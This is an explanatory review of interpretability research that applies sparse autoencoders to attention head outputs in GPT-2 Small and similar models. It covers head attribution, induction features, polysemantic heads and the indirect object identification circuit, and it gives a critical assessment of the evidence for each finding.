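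The researchers aimed for an L0 of about 20 and a loss recovered of about 80%, close to what Bricken and colleagues had reached on MLP neurons. They advise reporting the raw loss as well. A high loss recovered can hide failures on particular tasks. For example, the layer 0 dictionary recovers 99% of the loss with only three active features per token, yet its reconstructions noticeably worsen GPT-2 Small's performance on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names.

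### Which heads a feature writes to

Because z_cat keeps the heads separate, one can read off the weights how much each head has to do with a feature. Kissane and colleagues cut the decoder direction d of a feature into slices d_1, d_2 and so on, one per head, and compare their lengths:

h_k = ‖d_k‖ / (‖d_1‖ + ‖d_2‖ + … + ‖d_H‖)

H is the number of heads in the layer, and the scores h_k add up to 1. For example, in a layer with two heads of two dimensions each, a feature with the decoder direction (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) has the slices (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), with lengths 0.6 and 0.8. Head 1 gets a score of 0.6/1.4, or 43%, and head 2 gets 57%. In GPT-2 Small, a feature spread evenly over all 12 heads would give each 8.3%.

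Computing this weight-based head attribution requires no input text, so one can score every feature in a dictionary and rank the features for a given head. The researchers used these rankings to inspect all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small.

The score is only a proxy, as they acknowledge. It measures length in the coordinates of z_cat, before W_O is applied. If the block W_O^1 shrinks the direction (0.6, 0) to almost nothing, head 1 still gets its 43%, although that slice hardly affects the residual stream. The score also describes what the decoder writes when a feature is active, not what makes the encoder activate it.

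### Which heads and tokens activate a feature

For the encoder, the researchers use direct feature attribution (DFA), which splits a feature's pre-threshold activation exactly into one product w_k · z_k per head.

Suppose the encoder slices are w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.5, 0.5), and on a certain token the head outputs are z_1 = (2, 1) and z_2 = (1, 1). Then

w_1 · z_1 = 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2

w_2 · z_2 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

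The total is 3, and head 1 contributes two thirds of it. An encoder offset of −1 would lower the activation to 2, but DFA leaves the offset out because it doesn't belong to any head.

Head 1's share can be split again. With the attention weights held fixed, each source token j contributes A_ij (w_1 · v_j). Say head 1 puts 0.75 of its attention on token A, whose value vector is (2.4, 1), and 0.25 on token B, whose value vector is (0.8, 1). The weighted sum is (2, 1), as above. The contributions are

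token A: 0.75 × (1 × 2.4 + 0 × 1) = 1.8

token B: 0.25 × (1 × 0.8 + 0 × 1) = 0.2

They add up to head 1's contribution of 2. Token A gets 75% of the attention but supplies 90% of the contribution, because its value vector also has a larger component along the direction the feature detects. If its value vector had been (0, 1), it would have contributed nothing despite the attention. An attention pattern alone therefore doesn't reliably show what a head copied.

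With a residual stream SAE, this split by head and source token requires an extra step to trace the feature back to the head outputs. However, a z_cat feature covers only what this attention layer moves to a position, not what the residual stream already contained there.

To summarise DFA over a whole dataset, the researchers divide each head's sum of squared contributions by the same sum for all heads, and call the result the fraction of variance explained. Squaring gives more weight to the largest contributor, so this measure makes a feature look more concentrated in one head than the plain contributions would. On the single token above, head 1 supplies 67% of the total but 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the sum of squares.

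Attribution by DFA and by decoder weights usually picks out the same heads, but not always. For one feature in the GELU-2L dictionary, a head was important by DFA but not by decoder weights, and the team could not fully explain why.

### Tracing a feature through several layers

Kissane and colleagues also continue the attribution backwards from a source token's value vector to the outputs of earlier layers, a procedure they call recursive DFA. It holds the normalisation divisors fixed as well as the attention patterns, and it needs a second set of dictionaries, trained on the residual stream. The steps are:

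1. Choose an attention feature that is active at some position.
2. Split its pre-threshold activation among the source positions, as in the example above.
3. At an important source position, split the value vector among the residual stream features active there, plus the part that the residual stream SAE fails to reconstruct.
4. Split each of those residual stream features among the embedding and the outputs of all earlier attention layers and MLPs.
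5. Break the output of an earlier attention layer into its own attention features.
6. Take one of these features, treat the source position as the new starting position, and repeat.

In one example, the input to GPT-2 Small is "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She". Tracing back from a layer 3 attention feature at "She" leads to the token "anda" in the first name, where two residual stream features contribute. One is most active on names that end in "anda", and the other responds to "Amanda" and makes last names more likely.

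A second example shows how much such a trace can leave out. The trace starts from the layer 10 attention feature with the highest activation at the end of the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The token "is" contributes 0.52 to this feature, "friend" 0.31, and "Dave" only 0.11. At "is", the researchers follow one residual stream feature back to layer 2, where they find an attention feature active on tokens following "Dave". They conclude that the model routes information about Dave through "is" to the end of the sentence.

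That conclusion is plausible, but the chosen residual stream feature accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.52. The SAE's reconstruction error, at 0.13, is the largest single item at "is". The MLP in layer 5 contributes the most to the residual stream feature, about 3.1, compared with about 2.6 and 2.2 from attention layers 2 and 3.

The trace cannot continue through that MLP because its activation function is nonlinear. A complete trace would need something like a transcoder for the MLPs, and an explanation of why each head attended where it did.

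### Families of attention features

The group found three kinds of feature in every model it studied. Induction features are active when the current token has occurred before, and they predict the token that followed it then. Local context features stay active for a short stretch of text with a clear end, such as a question or a passage in parentheses. High-level context features are active through most of a text and track its subject.

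All three involve bringing earlier information to the current position. One high-level context feature in GELU-2L responds to texts about pets. A single head contributes most of its activation by attending to earlier words such as "dog" and "canine" and copying information from them. These words account for most of the feature's squared DFA by source token, and for over 90% when the activation is above 2. When active, the feature makes further pet words more likely.

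The GPT-2 Small dictionaries contain more families of features. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* describes successor features, which predict the next item in a series such as 15, 16, 17, and features that predict a name from earlier in the text. Suppression features make an earlier token less likely. Duplicate token features and induction features both activate on repeated tokens, but DFA attributes a duplicate token feature mainly to the earlier copy of the token and an induction feature mainly to the token after that copy.

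Most of these families match behaviour that researchers had already found in individual heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists induction, successor, name mover and copy suppression heads among those found in earlier work, which mostly tested heads on tasks chosen in advance. The SAEs were trained on ordinary text instead, so the agreement supports both methods. This support is weakened because the people interpreting the features knew about the earlier findings. The team acknowledges that familiar families are easier to spot and are probably overrepresented in its reports.

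One surprising family includes a layer 9 feature that predicts "half" after phrases such as "two and a". To make this prediction, a model has to recognize both that the recent words are "and a" and that a number came before them. One would expect an MLP to combine these facts, since its nonlinearity can act as a logical AND.

### The "board" feature

The most thoroughly studied feature is one in the GELU-2L dictionary that predicts "board" by induction. If a text contains "chalkboard" and later "chalk", the feature should be active on the second "chalk".

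To test this, Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple rule that finds such cases in text, then compared its matches with the feature's activations. Nearly all the tokens with high activations fit the rule, but many with low activations do not. Some of these are looser cases of induction that the rule misses. The researchers suggest two other explanations. The dictionary has about 16,000 features for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so the SAE may be using the "board" feature to help approximate things for which it has no dedicated feature. Superposition would also cause some interference between features. Most of the feature's total activation still comes from "board" induction, because its activations on other tokens are weak.

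In a million tokens, there were also 68 cases where the feature should have been active under the rule but wasn't. The researchers checked each one by hand, and in all of them "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because another token was a stronger candidate for induction. The count would be more informative alongside the number of cases the feature got right. Over the same number of tokens, the feature's activity had a moderate correlation of 0.50 with the rule, though the rule gives only yes or no while the feature's activity varies in strength.

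Two tests suggest that the feature is specific to predicting "board" by induction. When a random sequence of tokens was repeated, the feature was active only where "board" came next, whereas a general induction feature would have been active throughout the repeat. The feature was also inactive at the end of "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where the model strongly expected "board", but it became active once the researchers added an earlier "chalkboard" to the sentence.

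The researchers then measured how the feature affects the model's predictions. Its decoder direction d lies in the space of z_cat, so it has to pass through W_O and then W_U, which turns the residual stream into next-token scores. The largest entry of W_U W_O d is the one for "board". The researchers also inserted the SAE into the model and removed the feature wherever it was active in 10 million tokens. Cases where "board" was the next token accounted for 82% of the resulting rise in loss. The remaining 18% fell on other tokens, so the feature has some effects that its description does not cover. Some of these may run through the MLP that follows the attention layer. When the researchers removed only the feature's input to that MLP, "board" accounted for 55% of the rise in loss, compared with 84% when they removed only the feature's direct effect on the prediction.

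DFA traces the feature almost entirely to head 1.6 (layer 1, head 6, counting from zero), which accounts for 94% of the variance over 10 million tokens. Because this measure squares contributions, the head's share of the unsquared sum could be lower. It would be about 80% if one other head supplied all the rest in a constant proportion. Tests on repeated random tokens had already identified head 1.6 as an induction head. The source tokens are also consistent with induction, since earlier copies of "board" explain most of the variance, and more than 99.9% when the activation is at least 5.

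Head 1.6 has to find the earlier "board" to copy from it. In the usual account of induction, a head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came before it, so "board" carries the information that "chalk" preceded it. A later head can then match the second "chalk" to that information. The team tested this on one example by changing the first half of an earlier "motherboard" so that the repetition disappeared. They then swapped individual head outputs between the original and changed text, and found that the feature depended on the output of a layer 0 head that attends to the previous token.

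### How many induction features there are

"Board" is one of a large family of induction features. To find others, the researchers selected the 586 features with a weight-based attribution of at least 60% to head 1.6. For each feature, they gathered 200 texts containing the token it most strongly predicts. They counted it as an induction feature if, in more than 60% of cases, it was inactive before the first occurrence of a pair of tokens and active when the first token of the pair appeared again. Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 control features that had less than 10% attribution to the head.

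Removing head 1.6 from the model turned off 443 of the 450, so the attribution from weights agrees well with the effect of removing the head. The same procedure worked in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, where *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports that 117 of 158 candidates passed. The threshold there was 50% attribution to the layer's one induction head.

Kissane and colleagues put the induction family at 5% of the live features in the GELU-2L dictionary. That figure fits the 586 candidates, while the 450 that passed the test make up about 3.6%. If a model has an induction feature for every token in its vocabulary, a complete dictionary needs at least 50,000 features for induction alone, and other families may be just as large. An SAE also gets few examples from which to learn each induction feature, because the feature is active only when a particular token is about to repeat.

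The researchers knew of no induction features in earlier MLP dictionaries and suggested that the family might be unique to attention. The earlier dictionaries are weak evidence for this. The one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, came from a one-layer model, and the mechanism described above requires two attention layers. In deeper models, an MLP could in principle respond to an induction head's output.

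### A feature that several heads compute

Another GELU-2L feature is active in questions that begin with "Which". The team checked it against a rule that selects up to ten tokens after "Which" and stops at punctuation. Again the match was close at high activations and poor at low ones. In the middle range, all the false matches were questions with a lower-case "which", which the rule wrongly excluded. When active, the feature makes question marks more likely, which fits its role of tracking an unfinished question.

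Three heads in the layer each explain more than 10% of this feature's variance, and no single head dominates as one does for "board". Together, the heads mainly copy from "Which". Tokens of that word account for over half the variance, and for over 95% when the activation is above 2. Each of the three heads with the largest contributions also copies mainly from "Which". Separate SAEs for each head would have split this signal, so the example supports the decision to train on z_cat.

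A dictionary feature that spans multiple heads doesn't show that the model itself treats the signal as one feature. When a text contains two copies of "Which", head 1.7 attends mostly to the more recent one, while head 1.3 attends about equally to both. The heads may be doing slightly different jobs that coincide on most texts, so the team left open whether the feature is an example of attention superposition.

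The SAE's loss also favors merging such signals. Suppose two heads each contribute a vector of length 1, always on the same tokens. The two vectors are perpendicular because they occupy different coordinates of z_cat. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the vectors would give the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The SAE will therefore tend to merge the signals of heads that are active together, regardless of how later layers use them.

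Many features in the GELU-2L dictionary draw on several heads in this way, while others depend almost entirely on one. Some of the multi-head features may come from the sparsity penalty and others from the model itself. To tell them apart, one would have to change the heads individually and check whether each contribution has the same effect on the rest of the model.

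## Heads and circuits of GPT-2 Small seen through attention features

Kissane and colleagues used their z_cat dictionaries to survey every head in GPT-2 Small. They then used them to investigate why the model has two induction heads in one layer, and to fill a gap in a well-known account of how it picks the right name in a sentence. Each time, the team formed a hypothesis from the features and tested it on the model without an SAE.

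### A survey of all 144 heads

For each head, the team ranked the layer's features by weight-based head attribution and kept the top ten. For each of these features, Robert Krzyzanowski examined by hand the texts where it is most active, the source tokens that contribute most to it, and the next tokens it makes more likely. When a head's features had something in common, he recorded that as a possible role for the head.

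The heads' roles change with depth. In layers 0 to 3, most features respond to single tokens or pairs of tokens. The top six features of head 0.1, for example, are all variants of "of". From layer 4 onwards, more features respond to grammatical constructions and meanings. Head 7.9 has features for reasoning and justification ("just because", "we believe"), and head 8.5 has features for compound phrases such as "either A or B". Layer 9 contains some of the most abstract groups of features, including features in head 9.0 for things done to eyes. By layer 11, most features again concern grammar and completing token pairs. This summary describes how the layers differ rather than what most of their features do, since simple features occur at every depth.

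Researchers had already assigned roles to some heads without using SAEs, so the survey can be partly checked against their findings. All the top features of head 4.11 fit its known role of attending to the previous token, and eight of the ten for head 3.0 fit its role of detecting repeated tokens. Krzyzanowski mostly did not know in advance which heads others had studied, so these matches are good evidence that the ranking finds real functions.

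Examining ten features per head doesn't reveal every role a head plays. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a list of the heads that GPT-2 Small uses to choose between two names, which includes head 0.1 as a detector of repeated tokens. Its six "of" features give no hint of this role. A head's part in one task may not be its most prominent role on ordinary text, and ten features out of more than 24,000 can easily miss it.

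Of the three studies, the survey depends most on using z_cat. A dictionary trained after the output projection W_O has no separate slice for each head, so its weights alone would not give the rankings. DFA could still attribute its features to heads by passing each head's output through its own block of W_O, but that requires running the model on a large body of text. The extra work might be worthwhile, because the rankings by weights and by DFA differ for a few heads, including 8.5, and the team recommends DFA to anyone repeating the survey.

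### How many heads have several roles

A head is called polysemantic if it has several unrelated roles. Krzyzanowski sorted the heads as follows:

| Top ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

Kissane and colleagues treat only the 14 heads in the first row as candidates for a single role. They infer that the other 130 heads, or about 90%, each perform at least two tasks. If the eight heads with minor exceptions also have a single role, the figure falls to 85%.

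The team checked the roles of one head, 10.2, without SAEs. Some of its top features copy digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8… Image 5/8". Others predict the random-looking characters at the end of web links, such as those after "pic.twitter.com/". The team wrote artificial texts for each task, removed the layer 10 heads one at a time, and measured how much the model's loss rose. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks. Attempts to confirm the roles of other heads on web text gave messier results, often because the proposed role was too broad.

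Kissane and colleagues describe their percentage of polysemantic heads as a lower bound. They argue that one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has a second role, while ten related features are only weak evidence that it has a single role, because the eleventh might be different. This argument assumes that every unrelated feature reflects something else the head does.

A feature might instead look unrelated because nobody can interpret it. In the team's random samples, about 80% of the live features in GPT-2 Small were interpretable. If each of a head's top ten features independently had the same chance of being interpretable, all ten would be interpretable for only about 11% of heads (0.8¹⁰). That is close to the 9.7% that passed, so the low pass rate could partly reflect the quality of the dictionaries. The calculation is crude, since the features most attributed to a head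 may well be easier to interpret than random ones.

The result also depends on how broadly one defines a role. All ten features of head 5.10 track the subject of a text and make related words more likely. Krzyzanowski classed the head as polysemantic because some of the subjects are unrelated, but the team acknowledges it could also count as a general "context" head.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study of attention heads from Anthropic, raises a more basic problem with counting features. An SAE feature on attention outputs writes along a single direction, but a head can perform the same operation on many different contents. An SAE splits copying by induction, for example, into many features like the one for "board". The survey grouped these features correctly because researchers already knew what they had in common. The features of a less familiar operation might look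 unrelated.

Luger and colleagues found a possible example in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They had previously studied a head that copies the label of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. In other texts, the same head helps to classify sentiment or track the speakers in a dialogue, with different features active in each case. However, the head's key matrix maps features for "correct answer" and other kinds of relevant content close together, even though they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one role, copying whatever content the model has marked as relevant, but they aren't fully convinced.

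In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small has one main role across the whole training distribution. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head makes that token less likely. This accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact. Kissane and colleagues traced a suppression feature to the same head, but the survey's list of notable heads omits 10.7.

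Research outside the SAE literature also provides evidence that heads can have several roles. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) used statistical tests on BERT. Depending on the task, 42% to 89% of the heads that linked grammatically related words also attended mainly to nearby words. Some overlap is inevitable because grammatically related words tend to be close together. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reports mixed results for GPT-2 XL. Removing the 99 heads associated with naming an object's category also reduced accuracy on a control task from 0.71 to 0.41, whereas removing 38 heads associated with capital cities destroyed the model's ability on the capital cities task but left the control task intact.

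In the clearest example, Luger and colleagues examined an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had studied for its role in measuring line width. The head attends from one newline to the previous one, between the parts of a long word split by the tokenizer, and between the two tokens of a year such as 1776. PCA separated the head's queries, keys and outputs into a cluster for each behaviour.

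They also point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. A neuron adds only one direction to the residual stream, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. A head in GPT-2 Small can write in 64 dimensions and keep two unrelated signals perpendicular. A high rate of polysemantic heads is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 Small spreads its behaviours over several heads. The survey couldn't detect it either, because it selected the features that depend most on one head. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example of such spreading in a real language model.

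This evidence makes it likely that many heads have several roles. The 90% figure is much less certain because it depends on one person's groupings, one small model, and the assumption that unrelated features mean unrelated roles.

### Two induction heads in layer 5

Language models often have many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. Kissane and colleagues compared two in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, heads 5.1 and 5.5, by looking at the top ten features for each.

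Heads 5.1 and 5.5 each have a feature that predicts a hyphen by induction. For the feature attributed to head 5.5, usually only the current token matches an earlier one. In the top examples for the head 5.1 feature, at least two consecutive tokens match, and in the strongest example four do. The team therefore proposed that head 5.5 mostly performs short-prefix induction, which needs only one matching token, while head 5.1 specialises in long-prefix induction, which needs at least two. If a text contains "New York City" and later "York", a short-prefix head can attend to "City", but a long-prefix head would do so only if the full "New York" appeared again.

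They tested this with the induction score, a head's average attention to the token that induction would predict next. On random sequences with repeated parts, head 5.1 scored less than 0.3 when one token matched and more than 0.7 when the match was longer. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one matching token, and its score rose less sharply with longer matches.

They then took examples of long-prefix induction from the training data and replaced one token so that only one matching token remained. In the example above, this would mean replacing the second "New" and leaving "York". The average score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, so it almost stopped attending to the predicted token, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

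Two further tests supported this. As the match got longer, head 5.1's direct contribution to the correct next token rose sharply, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant. The team also looked at places in a random sample of training text where each head attended strongly to some token. In those places, head 5.1 was mostly matching long prefixes, and head 5.5 was mostly matching single tokens.

This is the best supported of the three findings, because all four tests measure the heads directly. Someone could have discovered the difference from attention patterns alone, and earlier researchers had found long-prefix induction in both induction heads of a two-layer model. The team learned from the SAE features which difference to test for. This required separating the features of two heads in the same layer, which z_cat makes easy.

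The difference may also explain why *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* doesn't include head 5.1 among the induction heads involved in choosing between two names. It lists 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9. In the prompts for this task, a name is repeated but the token before it usually isn't, so a head that requires a longer match would contribute little. The redundancy question remains open, since the list includes three induction heads in layer 5 even without 5.1.

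The features also don't explain how head 5.1 checks for a longer match, because that depends on its queries and keys. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traces the head's attention in a text that contains "in WebM" twice. At the second "Web", the head attends to the first "M". The most important feature pairs matched the current token, "Web", with the token before the first "M", which is also "Web". The word "in" comes before "Web" both times, which fits the long-prefix account, but those pairs don't show why the head would need this longer match.

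### The indirect object identification task

A typical prompt for this task is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". John, the subject, appears twice, and Mary, the indirect object, appears once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 Small on 100,000 such prompts. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

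Their usual measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

They identified 26 heads that do most of the work and sorted them into seven classes. The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. These include induction heads, which attend to the token after the first "John".
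2. S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 copy this information to the last token of the prompt. There it changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. Name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 attend mainly to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found these heads by path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another with the values from a different prompt and measures the change in the output. They concentrated on attention, but the model can't perform the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

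In this account, the heads in the first step send later heads a "positional signal" indicating where the first "John" was. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarises it as an instruction not to attend to the name in the first or second position, depending on where the subject appears. Nobody had worked out whether the signal encodes the name's absolute position, its distance from the repeat, or something else.

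### Finding the positional signal with SAE features

Before looking for this signal, Kissane and colleagues checked which of their SAEs preserved the model's ability to do the task. They replaced the attention outputs of one layer at a time with SAE reconstructions. The logit difference stayed close to normal for layers 1 to 6 but fell noticeably for layers 0, 7 and 8.

It rose in layers 9 to 11, but the reconstructions were probably damaging the computation rather than improving it, because the model's probabilities for all next tokens had changed substantially. The team suspects that the late dictionaries lack features for the heads that normally lower the score of the correct name. Features for individual names may also be too rare for an SAE to learn. As a result, the team could study how layers 5 and 6 detect the repeated name but could not follow the circuit to the output.

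They began with layer 5, writing its z_cat vector at the second occurrence of the subject as a sum of SAE features plus the reconstruction error. Including the error left the model's behaviour unchanged. They then removed one feature at a time. Hundreds of features were active at this position on at least one prompt, but only three reduced the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error had comparatively little effect.

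The same three features stood out when the team patched only the path from layer 5 to the values of the S-inhibition heads. All three respond to repeated tokens, and they differ in where the word "and" was the first time:

- Two features are active if the earlier copy came before "and". They matter most for prompts that begin "When John and Mary".
- One feature is active if the earlier copy came after "and". It matters most for prompts that begin "When Mary and John".

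An attention pattern would not reveal this difference, because the induction head attends to the token after the first "John" in both cases. The team interpreted the three features only briefly, by looking at examples. But it also found similar features in layers 3 and 6 when it searched only for the features with the largest effect on the task.

This suggested that the positional signal records whether the repeated name originally came before or after "and". To test the idea without SAEs, the researchers replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. They measured the result on a linear scale where 0% is the logit difference after setting these attention outputs to zero and 100% is the normal logit difference.

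The first test replaced all the names in the prompt and added text both at the beginning and between the two occurrences of the subject. These changes altered every absolute position and the distance between the two occurrences, but left the name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of the logit difference.

In the second test, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%. They later tried other replacements:

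| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
| comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

The first test rules out absolute position and distance as the main signal. It can't rule out a signal for "first name" or "second name", because the name before "and" is always the first one. The second test replaces "and" but leaves the order of the names unchanged, so a signal based only on order should have remained.

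Kissane and colleagues' conclusion that the signal is determined solely by the name's position relative to "and" is stronger than the evidence allows. Replacing "and" with "plus" preserves about two thirds of the logit difference, and the layer 3 feature also responds to names followed by "or". The model may be tracking words that join two names, with "and" as the most common case. Some of the replacements also change the sentence's grammar, which could affect the result in other ways. Because the name is still repeated in every altered prompt, part of the 29% to 68% of the logit difference that remains may come from the signal that a repetition has occurred.

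Ge and colleagues independently found "and" features in the same task. In a prompt that begins "When John and Mary", the second "John" activated an induction feature that makes "and" more likely, even though "and" does not come next. This is probably the same kind of signal that Kissane and colleagues describe. The token after the first "John" is "and", so an induction head that attends there will copy information about "and". With the names in the opposite order, the token after the first "John" is "went", so the model must get information about "and" in some other way. Ge and colleagues found that the two name orders use the same heads but completely different features. They worked from individual prompts and warn that their results may not generalise.

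Their work also shows that this discovery did not require z_cat. They trained their SAEs on the output of each attention block, apparently after W_O, and still found features that depend on "and". In another example, they even divided a feature's activation among the heads. Kissane and colleagues removed features from a whole layer's output, and their two prompt tests also replaced whole outputs, so any good attention dictionary could have led them to the same hypothesis. Here, z_cat mainly helped them quickly attribute the three features to head 5.5.

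In the last part of the study, the researchers examined how the layer 5 features affect the attention of name mover head 9.9 after S-inhibition head 8.6 has copied them to the end of the prompt. This required features from a second site, so they used attention features for the query and residual stream features for the key. On the key side, most of the effect came from two features for names that follow "and".

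If the prompt begins "When Mary and John", the matching features make head 9.9 attend less to "John", as the earlier account predicts. If it begins "When John and Mary", they make the head attend more to "Mary", so the S-inhibition head promotes the correct name in addition to any suppression of the wrong one. Across 100 prompts, eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in this part of the attention score, while all the terms involving SAE reconstruction errors explained about 15%. This analysis covers only one path, through one S-inhibition head and one name mover head. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which applies sparse features to GPT-2 Small's mistakes, uses the same task, partly because new results can be compared with the known circuit.

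## Treating each head separately

Kissane and colleagues joined the heads' outputs because one feature might draw on several heads. Two other projects gave the autoencoder one head's output at a time. O'Neill and Bui did this to find which heads take part in a task (*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, 2024). Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues did it to describe features by explicit rules about the input (*Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, 2025).

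### One autoencoder for every head

O'Neill and Bui trained their SAE on the per-head result W_O^k z_k. Their equation for a head's output leaves out the output projection, but the vectors they trained on have 768 numbers, the width of the residual stream in GPT-2 Small. Each head's z has its own coordinates, but the per-head results all use those of the residual stream, so a single SAE can be used for all 144 heads.

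For each task, O'Neill and Bui prepared 250 positive prompts, which the model can complete correctly using the circuit in question, and 250 negative prompts, which look similar but have no correct completion. For indirect object identification, they made the negative prompts by replacing the second mention of the repeated name with a third name. They averaged each head's output over all tokens in a prompt, giving 144 vectors per prompt, one per head.

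They then trained the SAE on ten prompts, or 1,440 vectors. It had 200 features, so it compressed its input. The idea is that such a small dictionary can reconstruct the vectors well only if it captures what distinguishes positive from negative prompts. Training on more prompts lowered the scores on both GPT-2 tasks.

After training, they kept only the number of the most active feature (the argmax) for each head and prompt. If feature 17 has the highest activation, the head's code for that prompt is 17, no matter how high the activation is or what else is active. They expect a head in the circuit to have codes on positive prompts that it never has on negative ones:

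score = (codes that occur only on positive prompts) / (codes that occur on any prompt)

Suppose a head has codes 3, 17 and 42 on positive prompts and codes 3 and 8 on negative ones. Two of its four distinct codes, 17 and 42, occur only on positive prompts, so its score is 0.5. A head that always had code 3 would score 0. Skipping the division by the number of distinct codes made little difference. A softmax then rescales the scores, and every head above a threshold counts as part of the circuit.

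A second version scores pairs of heads. For each pair, it counts the combinations of codes, such as 17 in one head and 5 in the other, that occur only on positive prompts. It keeps the half of the pairs with the highest counts and ranks each head by how many of those pairs include it.

### Comparison with earlier circuit-finding methods

O'Neill and Bui tested the method on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. Two of them, indirect object identification and greater-than (completing a range of years), use GPT-2 Small. In the third, docstring completion, a four-layer attention-only model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

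The table compares the SAE method with three others. ACDC tests connections by removing them one at a time, and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over the model's components, and HISP ranks heads using gradients. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random head from the known circuit ranks above a random head from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The SAE method uses the same settings for every task.

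| Task | Heads scored | Best earlier method | SAE codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | singly | 0.797 (subnetwork probing) | 0.853 |
| Greater-than | singly | 0.811 (subnetwork probing) | 0.832 |
| Docstring completion | singly | 0.941 (subnetwork probing) | 0.915 |
| Indirect object identification | in pairs | 0.836 (HISP) | 0.840 |
| Greater-than | in pairs | 0.812 (subnetwork probing) | 0.856 |
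| Docstring completion | in pairs | 0.972 (ACDC) | 0.914 |

The SAE method is ahead on both GPT-2 tasks and behind on docstring completion. Two of its four leads, 0.832 against 0.811 and 0.840 against 0.836, are smaller than the standard deviation of its own results. Tuning the settings for each task put it ahead in every comparison, by about 0.15 on the greater-than task when heads were scored in pairs, but by less than 0.01 on docstring completion. But the tuning relied on the known circuits, which nobody would have for a new task.

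The gain in speed is much clearer. ACDC takes several hours on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, while O'Neill and Bui report less than 15 seconds for their whole procedure, and under 3 seconds in one set of timings. Their method also found heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the correct name. ACDC found these heads only when its threshold was loose enough to include many irrelevant ones.

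However, the circuits it proposes are too large. At the best threshold, it selects 40 heads for indirect object identification, where the known circuit has 26, and 29 for greater-than, where the known circuit has 9. The selection is still far better than chance. When the researchers kept the 40 heads intact and gave all the others values from altered prompts, the logit difference was 3.62, close to the full model's 3.55. Keeping 40 random heads from outside the selection instead gave −2.23.

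The method probably selects extra heads partly because a head's output can differ between positive and negative prompts without the model using the difference. For greater-than, it selected several heads in layers 10 and 11, where earlier researchers had attributed the computation to the MLPs. Replacing the negative prompts with unrelated sentences considerably lowered the AUC on greater-than.

It is also unclear how much the SAE adds. As a baseline, O'Neill and Bui ranked heads without an autoencoder, by the distance between each head's average outputs on positive and negative prompts. With ten prompts, the baseline did worse than the SAE codes. With about 500, it reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.85 on the two GPT-2 tasks. The SAE method also needs all 500 prompts to count the codes for greater-than, so the baseline does about as well on that task. But on docstring completion, more prompts made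 the baseline worse.

The codes also reveal little about what a head does. The researchers trained a separate SAE with 100 features on greater-than prompts. Its activations separated the prompts almost perfectly by century but much less clearly by year, even though the year determines which completions are correct.

### Describing one head's features by rules

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the z of each head in GPT-2 Small, with 2,048 features per head. They otherwise largely followed Kissane and colleagues' training setup. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it strongly, which is subjective. Friedman and colleagues instead looked for rules they could derive from the model and test.

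To do this, they also write the attention layer's input as a sum of features, using residual stream SAEs that Joseph Bloom had published. Let u be the encoder direction of a head's feature. Let d_k be the decoder direction of an input feature at the source token (the key feature), and d_q that of an input feature at the current token (the query feature). Two scores then describe how they interact:

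value score = u · (W_V d_k)

attention score = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K d_k)

The value score measures how much the head's feature responds when the head copies from a token with the key feature. The attention score measures how strongly the query feature makes the head attend to that token. Both are computed from the weights alone and leave out the normalisation and the input SAE's reconstruction error.

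These rules are fairly simple because each feature belongs to one head and so depends on one attention pattern. A rule for a z_cat feature that draws on three heads would have to use three sets of attention scores and add three weighted sums.

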